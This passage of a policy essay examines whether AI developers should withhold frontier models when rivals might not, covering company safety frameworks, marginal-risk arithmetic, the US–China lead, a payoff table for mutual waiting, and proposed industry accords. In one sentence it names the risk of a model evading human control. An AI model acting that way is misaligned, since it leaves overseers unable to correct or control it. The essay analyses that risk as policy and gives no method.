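
| Company | What it promises to withhold | What rivals can change | Who decides |
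|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument, if Anthropic leads or all rivals are careful | The duty to delay ends with the lead, and does not arise if a close rival is careless | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A High model until its risks are sufficiently minimised; safeguards during development if Critical | A rival's poorly protected release may lead to lower requirements | Management, advised by an internal group |
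| Google DeepMind (2025) | General release of a model at a critical capability level until the company accepts its safety case | Adoption of some measures may depend on the rest of the industry | A corporate governance body |

If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends largely on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the risk report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. None of the three companies needs permission from anyone outside its own governance.

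If a developer's framework includes such an exception, the developer can use it and still comply with California's SB 53, which requires only that developers follow their own frameworks.

### What companies have held back anyway

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so its policy probably did not require it to withhold the model. About two months later, it released the newer Fable 5 to the public.

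Defenders could still use the model under the restriction, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed, and Anthropic did not visibly lose its position. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public in November, in the largest initial public offering on record. A company can evidently keep its best model from the public for a couple of months and remain competitive, though a single case proves little, and a two-year hold might have ended differently.

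On 30 November, Amodei announced a broader hold, under which Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improve. Constantin reports that the hold delayed some launches. This policy is close to conditional release as one company would practise it alone, except that it has no published limit on risk.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, a decision it describes as costly, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build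 more capable AI* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of its delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes weekend rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a wait.

### Small additions to a rising baseline

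Developers who defend a release by pointing to rivals usually cite marginal risk, which is only the risk their own model adds. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and a rule allows each release to add up to 0.2 percentage points. A model that adds 0.15 points passes. The next developer compares its model with a world that already contains the first one, finds that it adds another 0.15 points, and passes too. After ten such releases, the yearly chance has risen to 2.5%, although every developer measured correctly and stayed within the limit.

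A regulator could prevent this by measuring every release against the world as it was on a fixed date. The second model would then bring the total addition to 0.3 points and fail. That seems harsh on the second developer, whose model is no worse than the first, and it rewards whoever releases fastest. A shared limit on the total would be fairer. If that limit were 0.5 points, developers could release three models as they are. For all ten to fit, every developer, including those with models already on the market, would have to cut its addition from 0.15 to 0.05 points.

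Marginal risk can also hide the danger when there are only two models. Suppose two companies have similar models ready. Releasing either one alone would add 1 percentage point to the risk, because attackers have nothing comparable, but releasing the second would add only another 0.1. Each company expects the other to release and calculates that its own model adds 0.1, which is under the limit of 0.2, so both release. Together they add 1.1 points, whereas they would have added none if both had held back. Each company predicted the other's release correctly, but only because both reasoned in the same way.

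Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example with two companies, the risk was avoidable. A developer that uses this argument should therefore have to show that its rival has released a comparable model or would release one regardless. Anthropic partly addresses this problem. If it relies on marginal risk while the industry's total risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, what it gains by going ahead, and what it has done to raise the alarm and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

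### When one more model changes little

The argument that waiting achieves little when rivals do not wait is sometimes correct. If five equally capable models with equally weak safeguards are already on the market, blocking a sixth inconveniences its customers and hardly affects attackers. Anthropic made roughly this argument for Fable 5 in June.

The argument requires rival models to be equally capable at the dangerous task, since two models with the same average score may differ greatly at designing a pathogen. Attackers must also be able to access them as easily, so a rival model that only vetted companies can use is no substitute for a public one. Finally, the harm must come from people who would switch to a rival model. If the worry is that a model might itself evade human control, another risky model adds a second source of the same danger and does not make the first one safer.

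The benefit of waiting also depends on how soon a rival releases a model and how dangerous that model is. The model in the earlier examples added 4 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack. Suppose its developer holds it back for a year, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model after three months. The hold prevents only three months of the added risk, or about 1 in 10,000. If the rival's safeguards are better and its model adds only 1 in 10,000 a year, the hold prevents about 3.25 in 10,000, because attackers have neither model for three months and a much less useful one for the other nine. The argument that someone else will release a model anyway is therefore weak unless that developer's safeguards are also poor.

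Delaying a release by even three months can help if defenders get to use the model first, but if nobody fixes anything during the delay, it only postpones the attacks.

### China and the American lead

The objection is harder to answer between countries, because no American regulator can order a Chinese company to wait. Estimates of how far China trails are rough. Hassabis said in January 2026 that it was about six months behind at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. At the end of November, Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to 12 months. In the summer, a commentary from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, predicted that Chinese systems would probably match Fable 5 within months, many of them with fewer guardrails.

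Both executives run companies that compete with Chinese developers, and neither figure measures open-weight models in particular. The gap in general ability also matters less to a release decision than the gap at a specific dangerous task. In June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same minor flaws as Fable 5, so there was no gap for that task. Users can run open-weight models without filters, which makes the comparison worse for the careful developer. If the gap is about six months, holding back an American model gives defenders about six months before attackers can download something similar.

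But holding back a release is different from slowing development, because the developer can still use the model internally and train the next one. It loses revenue and some of what it would have learned from users. Anthropic's six-week training delay reduces a lead more. If nobody else slows down, it uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a 12-month one. A hold on release may even protect the lead, since foreign laboratories cannot distil a model without access to it.

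Critics said the June export controls also weakened trust in American suppliers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the sudden loss of Mythos and Fable as an example of the danger of relying too much on certain models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive backup for some uses. The research firm Gartner warned customers that governments, as well as vendors, could now interrupt their service. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, thought the restrictions on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. In CEPA's commentary, Elly Rostoum argues that the shutdown also hurt people defending their systems and taught allied governments that they were "at the mercy of a dependency".

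These are opinions without figures, like the industry's predictions of lost exports. The European Union had launched its programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology before the shutdown, so the shutdown cannot have caused it. Leicht added that no other country, including China, is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. The complaints were also mainly about losing a product already in use because of nationality, so they are a good reason to treat allies' citizens like Americans but only a weak reason to release models without a test.

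### Whether the race argument creates the race

Some critics think companies that cite the race are helping to cause it. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the frontier puts pressure on others to copy its safety practices. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

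In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and another towards superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both. If the best safety practices in the industry are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the first race does not make up for the second. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though with less force. This weakens the argument that a careful developer must keep up with the frontier to have any influence.

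Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic. But the example of the two companies shows how the critics could be right. When each developer releases because it expects the other to, a developer that announces it will not wait makes the other more likely to release.

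The China argument is open to a similar reply. Amodei says that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and rejects a general pause partly for that reason. But he also wants to slow frontier AI development, keep controls on chip exports and seek agreement with Beijing on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, America's lead gives it time to wait for a test, even though waiting might reduce that lead.

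### Waiting together

Whether a mutual promise would hold depends on what each company gains by breaking it. Suppose two companies would share profits of $20 billion if both waited for adequate safeguards. If only one releases early, it takes $14 billion and leaves the other $6 billion. The first poorly protected release costs each company an expected $6 billion from accidents and the shutdowns that might follow. A second adds only $1 billion, since attackers gain little from another similar model. The profits, in billions of dollars, are then:

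| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 8 |
| A releases early | A 8, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

If A trusts B to wait, A should wait too, because waiting yields 10 and releasing yields 8. If A expects B to release, A should also release, because releasing yields 3 and waiting yields nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the companies both release only if they distrust each other. A promise to wait that each can check would be enough to prevent this.

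If the first release would cost each company only $2 billion, A would earn $12 billion by releasing alone, so it would release even if it trusted B to wait. A penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to change A's decision. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the EU's 3% of turnover would be $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion, so both are too small. The power to block or withdraw the model would work better, because it would remove the gain from releasing.

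Companies say they would wait longer together than alone. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in June that no single lab should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Around the end of November, it proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, but it left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

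Such proposals are easy to make. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on arms control. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, an agreement would need several well-resourced laboratories, conditions for starting and lifting the pause, and somebody to oversee it.

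The only agreement companies have signed since then is weaker. On 29 September, six AI companies joined President Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits could still help if they let each company see how careful the others are, since Anthropic's second promise depends on that information.

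An agreement about release would be easier to check than one about training, because a company cannot secretly release a model to the public. Rivals would still need an auditor to tell them whether the model's safeguards met the agreed standard. A law could cover every company that sells in a country, including foreign ones, and so remove most of the commercial disadvantage there. It could not stop a criminal from downloading Chinese weights, so the United States would also need China to apply a similar condition before developers publish weights. So far, the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his essay.
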